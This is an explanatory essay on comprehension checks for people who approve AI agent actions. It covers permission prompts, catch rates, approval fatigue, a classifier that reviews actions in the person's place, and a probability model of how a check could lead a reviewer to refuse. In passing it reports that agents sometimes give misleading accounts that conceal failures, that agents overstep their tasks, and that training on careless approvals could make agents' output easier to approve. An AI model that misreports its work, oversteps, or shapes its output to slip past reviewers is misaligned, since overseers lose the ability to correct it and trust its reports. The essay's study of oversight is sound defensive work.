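# Comprehension checks as a defense against superficial human approval of AI agent actions

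## What a comprehension check is and what it is meant to prevent

A comprehension check requires a person to answer questions about a proposed action, or explain it, before their approval counts. Medicine and research on human volunteers have long used versions of it to find out whether someone understood an explanation before signing a form. Software developers have recently begun to propose the same thing for AI agents, which ask a person's permission before some actions and usually get it. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources and found the practice under the name "comprehension gate", which requires developers to show that they understand AI-generated code before they accept or merge it.

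Judging whether such checks work requires distinguishing three outcomes: passing the check, understanding the action, and making a better decision. A person can pass without understanding the action by copying the right words off the screen, or can understand it and approve it anyway because of a deadline or because the harm looked tolerable. The checks are meant to improve decisions, but passing is the easiest outcome to record.

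### Agents and approvals

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with some independence, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

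The reviewer is the person who must approve an agent's action or work before it goes ahead, and is often the person who set the task. The most familiar way to ask for approval is a permission prompt, a message that shows one proposed action for the reviewer to allow or refuse. In Manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network.

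Plan approval moves the decision earlier, so the reviewer accepts or rejects the agent's whole written plan. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, for example, the agent makes no edits until the reviewer has approved the plan. After accepting a plan in Claude Code, a reviewer can approve each edit by hand or let the agent proceed without routine prompts. In that case, one approval may cover many edits.

Review of finished work comes last, typically when a developer decides whether to merge an agent's code into the shared code base. This review can miss commands the agent ran and secrets it read, which may never appear in a code change, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. The output can also look fine when the process went wrong. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 1 of 10 assessments based on the output alone caught the agent's error, compared with 4 of 8 that also covered the steps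 behind it, though these numbers are very small.

In August 2026, Claude Code began starting sessions on most subscription plans in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). Those approvals are the natural place for a comprehension check.

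### What makes an approval superficial

An approval is superficial when the reviewer doesn't understand the action well enough to notice a reason to refuse it. A superficial approval does no harm if the action is sound. Speed is a poor sign of superficial approval. Someone who has run the same command a hundred times may judge it correctly in two seconds, while someone who spends a minute reading the agent's description but never looks at the command has approved it superficially. A high approval rate (97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, by Anthropic's count) also cannot by itself show how many approvals were superficial.

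Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe two routes to superficial approval. One is "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The other occurs when experienced developers pay attention to an agent's plan rather than its actions, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. This is risky because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures.

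*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts an account of effective human oversight that has four requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A superficial approval lacks epistemic access, which is roughly knowledge of what is going on. A comprehension check addresses that requirement but cannot supply causal power. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes an audit of Jarmak's own approval queue, which found ways for an action to run without involving the person. A quiz added to that queue would not have stopped those actions, whatever the person answered.

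### The forms of check, on one example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove unused columns from a company's customer database. The agent searches the company's web application code, finds no mention of a column called `plan_code`, and proposes to delete it from the live database. The permission prompt shows the command, `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN plan_code`, above the agent's summary: "Removes the unused column plan_code from the customers table. No application code refers to it. All tests pass. Rollback script included."

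The column is in use. A billing program in a separate repository, which the agent did not search, reads `plan_code` on the first of each month to set the price on every invoice. The rollback script would recreate the column but leave it empty, because the deletion destroys the stored values and only a backup still holds them.

A comprehension check could take four forms. In a recall question, the reviewer states a fact about the action. In a prediction question, the reviewer says what the action will change and whether it can be undone. In an explain-back, the reviewer describes the action and its effects in their own words. This is similar to teach-back in medicine, in which clinicians ask patients to restate what they heard so that the clinician can correct misunderstandings. In a written justification, the reviewer explains why the action should go ahead and gives the evidence.

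| Form | Question | Answer copied from the agent's summary | What a good answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which column does the command delete, and from which table? | "plan_code, from customers." Correct. | Nothing beyond the summary |
| Prediction | Which programs will fail or behave differently afterwards, and would the rollback script restore the data? | "None, and yes." Wrong twice. | A search of every repository, or a log of recent queries on the column; a look at the rollback script |
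| Explain-back | In your own words, what does this do to the data and to whatever reads it? | "It drops a column we don't use, and we can roll it back." Fluent and wrong. | The same investigation, and a grader who knows the facts |
| Written justification | Why is it safe to delete this column today? Name the evidence you looked at. | "No code refers to it and the tests pass." Plausible and wrong. | Evidence from outside the summary, such as the query log |

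The recall question is nearly useless here because a reviewer can answer it correctly and approve the deletion a second later. Part of the problem is the choice of question. Another recall question, "Which database will this command run against?", would be a better check because its answer (the live one) is in the connection settings and not in the summary. Where the answer is found matters at least as much as the form of the question. An explain-back can seem like a stronger check than it is, since a paraphrase of the agent's summary sounds like understanding, and a grader who has read only that summary would pass it.

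Reading the exact command is not enough, because nothing in it mentions billing. The reviewer also has to look at what the action uses or affects. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) study similar cases in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows. Their remedy includes showing the reviewer where the file's contents came from, along with the actual tool, file and recipient from a trusted record instead of the agent's paraphrase.

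The same problem affects the answer key. If the agent that proposed the deletion also writes the quiz, the answer key will list "none" for the prediction question, and the one reviewer who found the billing program will fail. Jarmak wants an independent checker to evaluate the generating system's work. Jarmak recommends questions similar to the prediction row above, in which reviewers predict which resources the action will affect, identify how to reverse it, and locate the evidence for the system's claims before they see the answers. Reviewers can answer "Have you reviewed this?" just by ticking a box. For database changes, Jarmak also suggests rehearsing the change and its rollback on representative data. A rehearsal would expose the empty column without a quiz, which is a reason to save questions for what a machine cannot test.

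Researchers who measure how well people understand code draw similar distinctions. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used four multiple-choice questions per task, on maintenance, summarization, mental execution and structure. Mental execution, which means working out what code will do without running it, is the closest of the four to a prediction question. Participants could see the code during the quiz but had at most three minutes, so that they could not put off reading it until the questions arrived.

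### What a comprehension check is not

An attention check is a survey or task item with a known correct response that shows whether the person read the instructions. A question that tells people to select "Green" is a good one by the standards of *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a guide from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. In a permission prompt, such an item would show that the reviewer was reading, but not what the reviewer knew about `plan_code`.

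A delay keeps the approve button inactive for a few seconds, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the command. A typed confirmation makes the reviewer enter the column name, `plan_code`, before the deletion runs. This helps prevent accidental approval, but the reviewer can simply copy the name from the screen. A general training course might explain how destructive database commands work, but it would take place weeks earlier and include no questions about this column. Some of these measures, like comprehension checks, are cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make a person do some thinking before they can accept or see an AI recommendation. Another example is having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's.

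### Screening, teaching and deterring

A check can improve decisions in several ways, which call for different designs. It can screen reviewers, so that if one cannot say what reads `plan_code`, someone else decides whether to delete it. It can teach, if the question about billing leads the reviewer to check the query log and learn something new. It can also deter careless approval, because people who expect a question may read more closely before it appears.

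Prolific's rules for study instructions combine the first two. Participants must be able to re-read the key information while they answer, and they must get at least two chances. Those who fail twice have to leave the study. Prolific says it hopes the check will prompt people to read what they skipped.

Letting reviewers retry a question helps them learn but makes the check worse at screening, because guessing succeeds more often. Someone who guesses at a question with four options passes 25% of the time with one try and 50% of the time with two. With three such questions, the chance of guessing through all of them rises from about 1.6% to 12.5%. Deterrence depends less on any single answer. Checking one approval in ten could be enough to deter carelessness, provided that reviewers cannot predict which one will be checked. The benefit would then show up mostly in the nine unchecked approvals.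 A high pass rate could therefore mean that the check taught people, that it deterred carelessness, or that it was too easy to screen anyone out.

### Catch rate and false refusal rate

Whether reviewers make better decisions needs a separate measure, the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong actions that they refuse or flag. The catch rate falls as overreliance rises, meaning that reviewers accept more AI output that is wrong. In live work nobody knows at the time which approvals were mistakes, so researchers and some organizations use planted errors, which are known bad actions or outputs placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them.

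The catch rate alone is easy to game, since a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. The false refusal rate, the share of sound actions that reviewers wrongly refuse, exposes this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people check AI work: scoring only the errors they catch "rewards suspicion". It borrows a combined measure from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling signals from noise:

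$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{catch rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false refusal rate})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A $d'$ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from sound ones, however many actions they refuse.

The table compares three hypothetical reviewers with the 80 volunteers whom Hossain and colleagues divided among four approval screens. For each screen, the data cover decisions on 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests. The rates are calculated from their counts, and the $d'$ values are approximate because they pool the decisions of 20 people per screen.

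| Reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0* |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0* |
| Refuses half, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Plus the exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| Plus the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

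*After the usual correction for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, with equal numbers of harmful and sound actions.*

Down the last four rows, people caught more unsafe requests but also refused more sound ones, so some of the higher catch rate reflects general suspicion. $d'$ rose too, which means they also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Accuracy on comprehension questions increased from 57.1% to 81.7%, but people did not have to answer correctly to approve a request, so the study does not test a comprehension check. It is also uncertain whether the final screen improved on the one before it. Adjusted unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

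False refusals matter more in practice than in an experiment where half the requests are harmful. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions were harmful, reviewers at the rates in the bottom row would stop seven or eight of those 10, along with about 140 of the sound ones. Each false refusal takes someone's time and gives them a reason to want the check removed.

A reviewer can correctly refuse an action without understanding what is wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were language models, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that the rejected recommendation violated. A reviewer who rejects the `plan_code` deletion because it is Friday afternoon has made the right decision, but it would not count as a right-reason hit, and the reviewer would probably approve the same command on Monday.

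## How people approve agent actions when nothing tests their understanding

A comprehension check is worth adding only if reviewers now approve harmful actions that they would refuse if they understood them. Most of the data on this comes from Anthropic, which cited figures from ordinary use and a controlled study to explain its August 2026 change to Claude Code. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

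### What the approval rate leaves open

Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97% suggests that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1 proposed action in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, and users who approved 97% would be refusing too often.

Users' settings are a stronger hint of how people treat approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that 80 involved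 automatic approval. A comprehension check attached to a prompt does nothing in sessions that bypass prompts, and a check that makes prompts more tiresome gives people another reason to turn them off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among careful code reviewers (61%) than among the rest (67%). Knowing about the risks was evidently not enough to make people read the prompts, since the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The survey data don't explain that gap.

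### One dangerous command per session

For the controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused this planted command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%).

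Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure. Even if reviewers stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still approve about 83% of dangerous commands. Some of the decline may also have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read.

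The study measures whether testers approved the command, not whether they understood it. A tester who approved it may not have read it, may have read it without seeing the danger, or may have understood it and decided that nothing in a throwaway environment needed protecting. Only the first two are superficial approvals. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose, which could raise the catch rate, but they also have deadlines and nobody evaluating them, which could lower it. I would be wary of applying the 13.6% to real work, or of assuming that the real figure is higher or lower.

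The false refusal rate is also missing, and the testers' $d'$ depends on it. Their $d'$ would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, but zero if they refused 13.6% of all prompts. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it chose both the commands and which results to publish.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate from an independent experiment. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 assistant actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, for a $d'$ of roughly 1.8. Reviewers of programming agents rarely have any of the advantages these participants had: prompts that described each action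 in plain language, no other work besides supervising, and a set of actions in which more than a third were overreach.

The overreach was also mild. Of those 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, while only 7 let it post publicly that they were traveling. Someone who approves the phone call probably understands it and doesn't mind. Their approval counts as a miss in the catch rate, but a comprehension check would have nothing to correct.

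Another 44 participants saw prompts only for the 10 actions that a model had escalated, including all 7 bad ones. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach. So removing routine prompts did not raise the catch rate, at least in a session too short for much fatigue to build up.

### Why plans draw more refusals than commands

Part of the gap between 39% and 3% exists because reviewers refuse plans for different reasons than they refuse commands. A reviewer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or changes too much, and then ask for another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 54% when it picks a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they step in because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Reviewers naturally object to an approach when they see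 the plan, and most of the commands that follow an accepted plan are routine.

Permission prompts are poorly suited to raising such an objection. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people can also approve repeatedly out of fatigue.

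Plans are also easier to judge because they describe in prose what the agent intends to do, while a prompt often shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 31 of its 290 damage reports to uninformative prompts. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Having something concrete to inspect may help. Developers in the survey who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although they may be more careful people in general.

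Timing probably contributes too. Reviewers see a plan before the work starts, when they are already thinking about the task, but approval prompts come later and interrupt whatever they have moved on to.

None of this shows that people catch harmful plans. The 39% figure comes from ordinary use, without planted errors, and many of the rejections may have been about taste or scope. A plan to remove unused columns from the customer database would sound reasonable to most reviewers, because it would not mention the billing program.

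### A classifier in the reviewer's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic ran it on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
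| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier (the last row before the total), so human review would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The version of the classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive summary cannot affect its decision. A prompt could leave out those explanations too. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly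 treated the user as having consented. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting the history of a branch.

Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The classifier's 89% is therefore an improvement on typical reviewing but not on the best reviewing. A comprehension check is meant to make more reviews careful, but the alternative is a classifier that already stops most clearly dangerous commands without taking anyone's time.

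Human review could still compete with a classifier when the relevant fact is outside the session. A classifier might block the `plan_code` deletion because it is irreversible, or allow it because the user asked to remove unused columns. Neither decision would take the billing program into account. In an August 2026 weblog post, Simon Willison raises a similar problem with a malicious software package whose installation command looks like an ordinary setup step. A reviewer could catch either problem, but only by investigating.

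Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

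These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 63 in both. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so its users may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. And a manual mode session can include commands that ran under a standing rule, which no reviewer saw. The comparison agrees with the controlled study but is much weaker evidence.

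### Longer changes and fewer comments per line

Open-source projects keep a public record of how people review finished code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analyzed 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before programming agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among merged changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed near 80%, but by June 2026 reviewers left 46% as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. For changes with detected AI use, the rate was 36% of the same baseline.

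The fall looks different when counted per change. These figures are calculated from the paper's monthly totals for merged changes that a person reviewed.

| Changes | Average length in lines | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI, January to March 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| No detected AI, April to June 2026 | 597 | 1.89 | 1.13 |
| Detected AI, April to June 2026 | 758 | 1.55 | 1.18 |

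Comments per change fell by only 22% where there was no detected AI use. Most of the drop in comments per line came from changes growing 63% longer. Whether reviewers paid less attention depends partly on what the extra lines were, and the line counts include generated files. The comparison between AI and human work is also imprecise, because many AI tools leave no trace and some changes in the "no detected AI" group surely contain AI-written code.

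Among accounts that merged 300 or more changes in a quarter, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In a fixed set of active repositories, the June figure was 44%. The paper defines these accounts by volume alone, so they are not necessarily AI agents.

Comment counts and coverage do not measure understanding or show how many errors got through. Bodkin and colleagues treat them as signs of where to look more closely, which is one reason they propose oral audits of the people responsible.

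In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 individual reviewers who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) during 2025. Their approval rate for these pull requests rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

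Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments. But if the agents' code had improved, reviewers would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. Without a direct measure of code quality, the study can't separate the two explanations.

### What careless approval would reward

Approvals could also shape future agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so that the model produces more of what people rated well. If an approval counted as a reward of 1 and a refusal as 0, a sound action would earn an average of one minus the false refusal rate, and a harmful action one minus the catch rate. The advantage of acting soundly would be:

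$$(1 - \text{false refusal rate}) - (1 - \text{catch rate}) = \text{catch rate} - \text{false refusal rate}$$

With an illustrative false refusal rate of 3% and a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers approve harmless actions 10.6 percentage points more often than harmful ones. At the 5% catch rate seen late in long sessions, the difference falls to 2 points. A more confident summary that raised approval of a harmful action by 3 points would then earn that action more reward than a harmless one. Training would favor actions that look acceptable, even though no one intended it.

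Mitchell and colleagues extend this into a potential feedback loop in which oversight wears people down, tired reviewers approve more readily, and training on those approvals makes agents' output easier to approve, which weakens oversight again. Their position paper presents no new data, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Prolonged reviewing weakens scrutiny | Observed within sessions, where the catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%. Lasting loss of skill is an inference from other uses of AI and automation. |
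| Reviewers approve harmful actions | Observed, though the reasons are unclear. |
| Developers treat approvals as evidence of success | Partly observed. Developers train on human feedback and track user disapproval, but the use of permission approvals as a reward is an assumption. |
| Training makes agents' plans and summaries easier to approve | Argued. Studies of chatbots that flatter users give indirect support. |
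| Those plans and summaries weaken scrutiny further | Argued. People do sometimes mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. |

Some evidence suggests that oversight doesn't steadily decline. Usage records cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be shifting their attention from approval prompts to the agent's work. Developers could use these interruptions as feedback, which careless clicking doesn't provide.

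The loop also depends on how much human feedback goes into training. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward feedback from AI models, which they think weakens people's ability to correct the system. This shift would also reduce the effect of careless approvals. The researchers propose looking for the missing link directly by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

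## How answering a question could lead a reviewer to refuse a harmful action

In the controlled study that produced the 13.6% catch rate, testers approved about six of every seven dangerous commands. A comprehension check can turn one of those approvals into a refusal by teaching the reviewer something, but only if the question relates to the hazard and the reviewer comes to understand the action by answering it, recognizes the hazard as a result, and then refuses. If any of these steps fails, the harmful action still goes ahead, even when the reviewer passes the check.

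### A model with four links

Each link has a probability. The table applies them to the `plan_code` deletion and gives each an invented value.

| Link | What has to happen | In the `plan_code` case | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | The question bears on the hazard | The check asks which programs will behave differently, not which column the command deletes | 0.5 |
| $u$ | Answering produces understanding | The reviewer opens the query log and learns that another program reads the column every month | 0.7 |
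| $d$ | Understanding reveals the hazard | The reviewer works out that this program sets invoice prices and will fail on the first of the month | 0.6 |
| $s$ | The reviewer refuses | The reviewer says no, although the team wants the cleanup finished today | 0.9 |

The links matter only for harmful actions that reviewers would otherwise approve. If $b$ is the catch rate without a check, those actions are a share $1 - b$ of all the harmful ones, so:

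$$\text{new catch rate} = b + (1 - b) \times q \times u \times d \times s$$

With 13.6% for $b$ and the assumed values in the table, this gives:

$$0.136 + 0.864 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \approx 0.30$$

The check would slightly more than double the catch rate, but reviewers would still approve 70% of harmful actions. Because the links multiply, losses build up quickly. If all four were 0.9, the new rate would be about 70%, and if all four were 0.5, it would be 19%, barely better than with no check. Improving the weakest link would help most. With the other values unchanged, making every question relevant ($q = 1$) would raise the rate to 46%, while persuading everyone who sees the hazard to refuse ($s = 1$) would raise it only to 32%.

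Each probability is conditional on the links before it, so multiplying them doesn't require the links to be independent. But this conditioning makes the probabilities hard to estimate from separate studies. Questions about subtle hazards are probably harder to answer, so a higher $q$ would probably bring a lower $u$. The values also have to describe reviewers who were about to approve something harmful, who probably understand less than the average reviewer.

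The formula covers only what a reviewer learns from a check, not deterrence or screening. It also assumes that a check never makes a reviewer miss a harmful action they would otherwise have caught. A question about the rollback script could cause such a miss by drawing the reviewer's attention away from something else in the prompt.

### What one extra catch costs

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 prompts a day, 1 in 500 is harmful, and each check takes 40 seconds. For the right-hand column, also assume that the system checks only the riskiest 5% of prompts and that those prompts contain 80% of the harmful actions.

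| | Check every prompt | Check the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per day | 200 | 10 |
| Harmful actions among them, per day | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Time spent answering, per day | 2.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Extra catches per day | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| Time spent answering per extra catch | 34 hours | 2.1 hours |

Checking every prompt would catch one extra harmful action about every 15 working days. Checking only the riskiest prompts would catch one every 19 days, with a sixteenth of the effort. Thirty-four hours might be worth spending to save a production database, but nobody would spend that long to save a scratch file.

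Some of the assumptions are better supported than others. Two hundred prompts fits Anthropic's description of "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Forty seconds per check is in line with *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, which allowed two to three minutes for four questions, though the participants had already spent at least two and a half minutes reading the code. Finding the billing program would take longer. At five minutes per check, each extra catch would take about 255 hours if every prompt had a check and 16 hours if only the riskiest did. The harm rate is a guess, and the time per extra catch is inversely proportional to it. At 1 harmful action in 5,000, every figure in the bottom row would be ten times higher.

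False refusals are another drawback. If the check made reviewers wrongly refuse one more sound action in every 100 (another invented number), checking every action would cause about 31 extra false refusals for each additional harmful action caught, while checking only the riskiest 5% would cause about two.

Targeted checks require a way to find the riskiest prompts. A system that can find them could instead block them or send them to a specialist, so the check also has to be worth its two hours compared with those alternatives.

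### Finding a question that bears on the hazard

If the person writing the question already knows about the billing program, they should tell the reviewer or block the deletion rather than hint at it in a quiz. A check is therefore most useful for hazards that nobody has identified yet, so its questions have to suit a whole type of action. To approve a deletion, for example, the reviewer could have to say what reads the data and where another copy is. For an outgoing message, they could have to say who will receive it and what the attachment contains.

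Then $q$ is the share of otherwise missed harms that such general questions cover. Organizations could estimate it by checking, for each of their own incident reports, whether the standard question would have pointed the reviewer to the problem. They would have to pick the questions before reading the reports, since it is easy to write a perfect question afterwards.

### Whether answering produces understanding

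Three findings from psychology bear on this link. The best known is the testing effect, in which people remember material better after recalling it, as in a test, than after studying it again. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis by Rowland of 61 comparisons between testing and restudying, in which testing had an average advantage of 0.50 standard deviations. That puts the average tested learner ahead of about 69% of those who restudied. Another meta-analysis, by Adesope and colleagues, compared testing with a wider range of study methods and found an advantage of 0.61.

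The testing effect is an effect on memory, though, and a reviewer deciding on a command doesn't need to remember it, because it is on the screen. The effect is better evidence that a check would help with later approvals than with the current one. Someone who had to find out in March that billing reads `plan_code` is more likely to remember it in June, when an agent proposes to rename the column.

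That benefit depends on transfer, because the later decision will rarely repeat the question. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer* notes that most experiments used identical material in practice and in the final test. Pan and Rickard's meta-analysis of transfer found a smaller advantage of 0.40, which doesn't appear with every kind of material. It did appear in a neuroscience course described in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, where students who practiced filling in one missing word in a statement about nerve fibers later did better on exam questions that left out a different part of the same statement. Transfer to unrelated subjects is rare. By analogy, a question about the rollback script might help a reviewer remember other things in the prompt, but it is unlikely to bring to mind a billing program that the prompt never mentioned.

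The effort of answering seems to matter. Endres and Renkl (2015), in *Mechanisms behind the testing effect*, had 47 university students read texts and then answer short questions, recall freely or reread. Testing improved memory more than rereading did, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers statistically controlled for mental effort. This is a correlation, because they did not assign students to different levels of effort. The result still suggests that copying `plan_code` from the prompt into an answer box would teach the reviewer very little. Testing also improved memory for material that the test had not covered, so questions that come close to the hazard without naming it might still help.

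*Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* reports that feedback, usually the correct answer, increases the testing effect. Such feedback is easy to provide in a classroom but harder to provide for an agent's action, because it requires an independent answer key. Meta-analyses disagree about whether multiple-choice or short-answer questions work better, so this research gives designers little reason to prefer either format.

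Self-explanation is closer to what a reviewer does, because people explain material while they are working on it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) summarizes research on tutoring software that prompts students to explain their problem-solving steps. Those students gained more conceptual understanding, and applied it better to new problems, than students with otherwise similar tutoring. Explaining worked examples also helped in algebra. This supports asking reviewers to explain an action rather than asking them recall questions. But the students did many exercises, on material the software could mark as right or wrong. A reviewer has one command and perhaps a misleading summary, and carefully explaining that summary could make its mistake more convincing.

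The third finding is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil (2002) measured it. They taught participants a seven-point scale and had them use it to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

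Agent actions involve many causal mechanisms, so reviewers probably overestimate how well they understand them, and an explain-back could make them notice this. But a reviewer who realizes they don't know what reads `plan_code` still has to find out. In the model, $u$ therefore depends on whether the reviewer has the time and access to investigate, which nobody in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments needed. A reviewer might also refuse just because they noticed the gap in their understanding, which would be sensible before an irreversible deletion. The formula omits this way of catching a harmful action.

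The wording of the question affects whether it reveals a gap in the reviewer's understanding. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people easily confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how its parts produce the result, and they may take "How does this work?" as a question about use. A reviewer asked "What does this command do?" can truthfully reply that it cleans up the table. It is much harder to answer "What happens to each program that reads this column, from the moment the command runs?" without knowing how the command affects those programs.

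An agent's summary may strengthen a reviewer's illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that this feeling will grow as access gets easier. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits permission prompts well because they put an explanation next to the approval button.

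### Whether understanding reveals the hazard

To estimate $d$, a study has to measure understanding and error detection separately, then measure how often people who understand an action notice what is wrong with it. Two studies from late 2026 come close to doing this.

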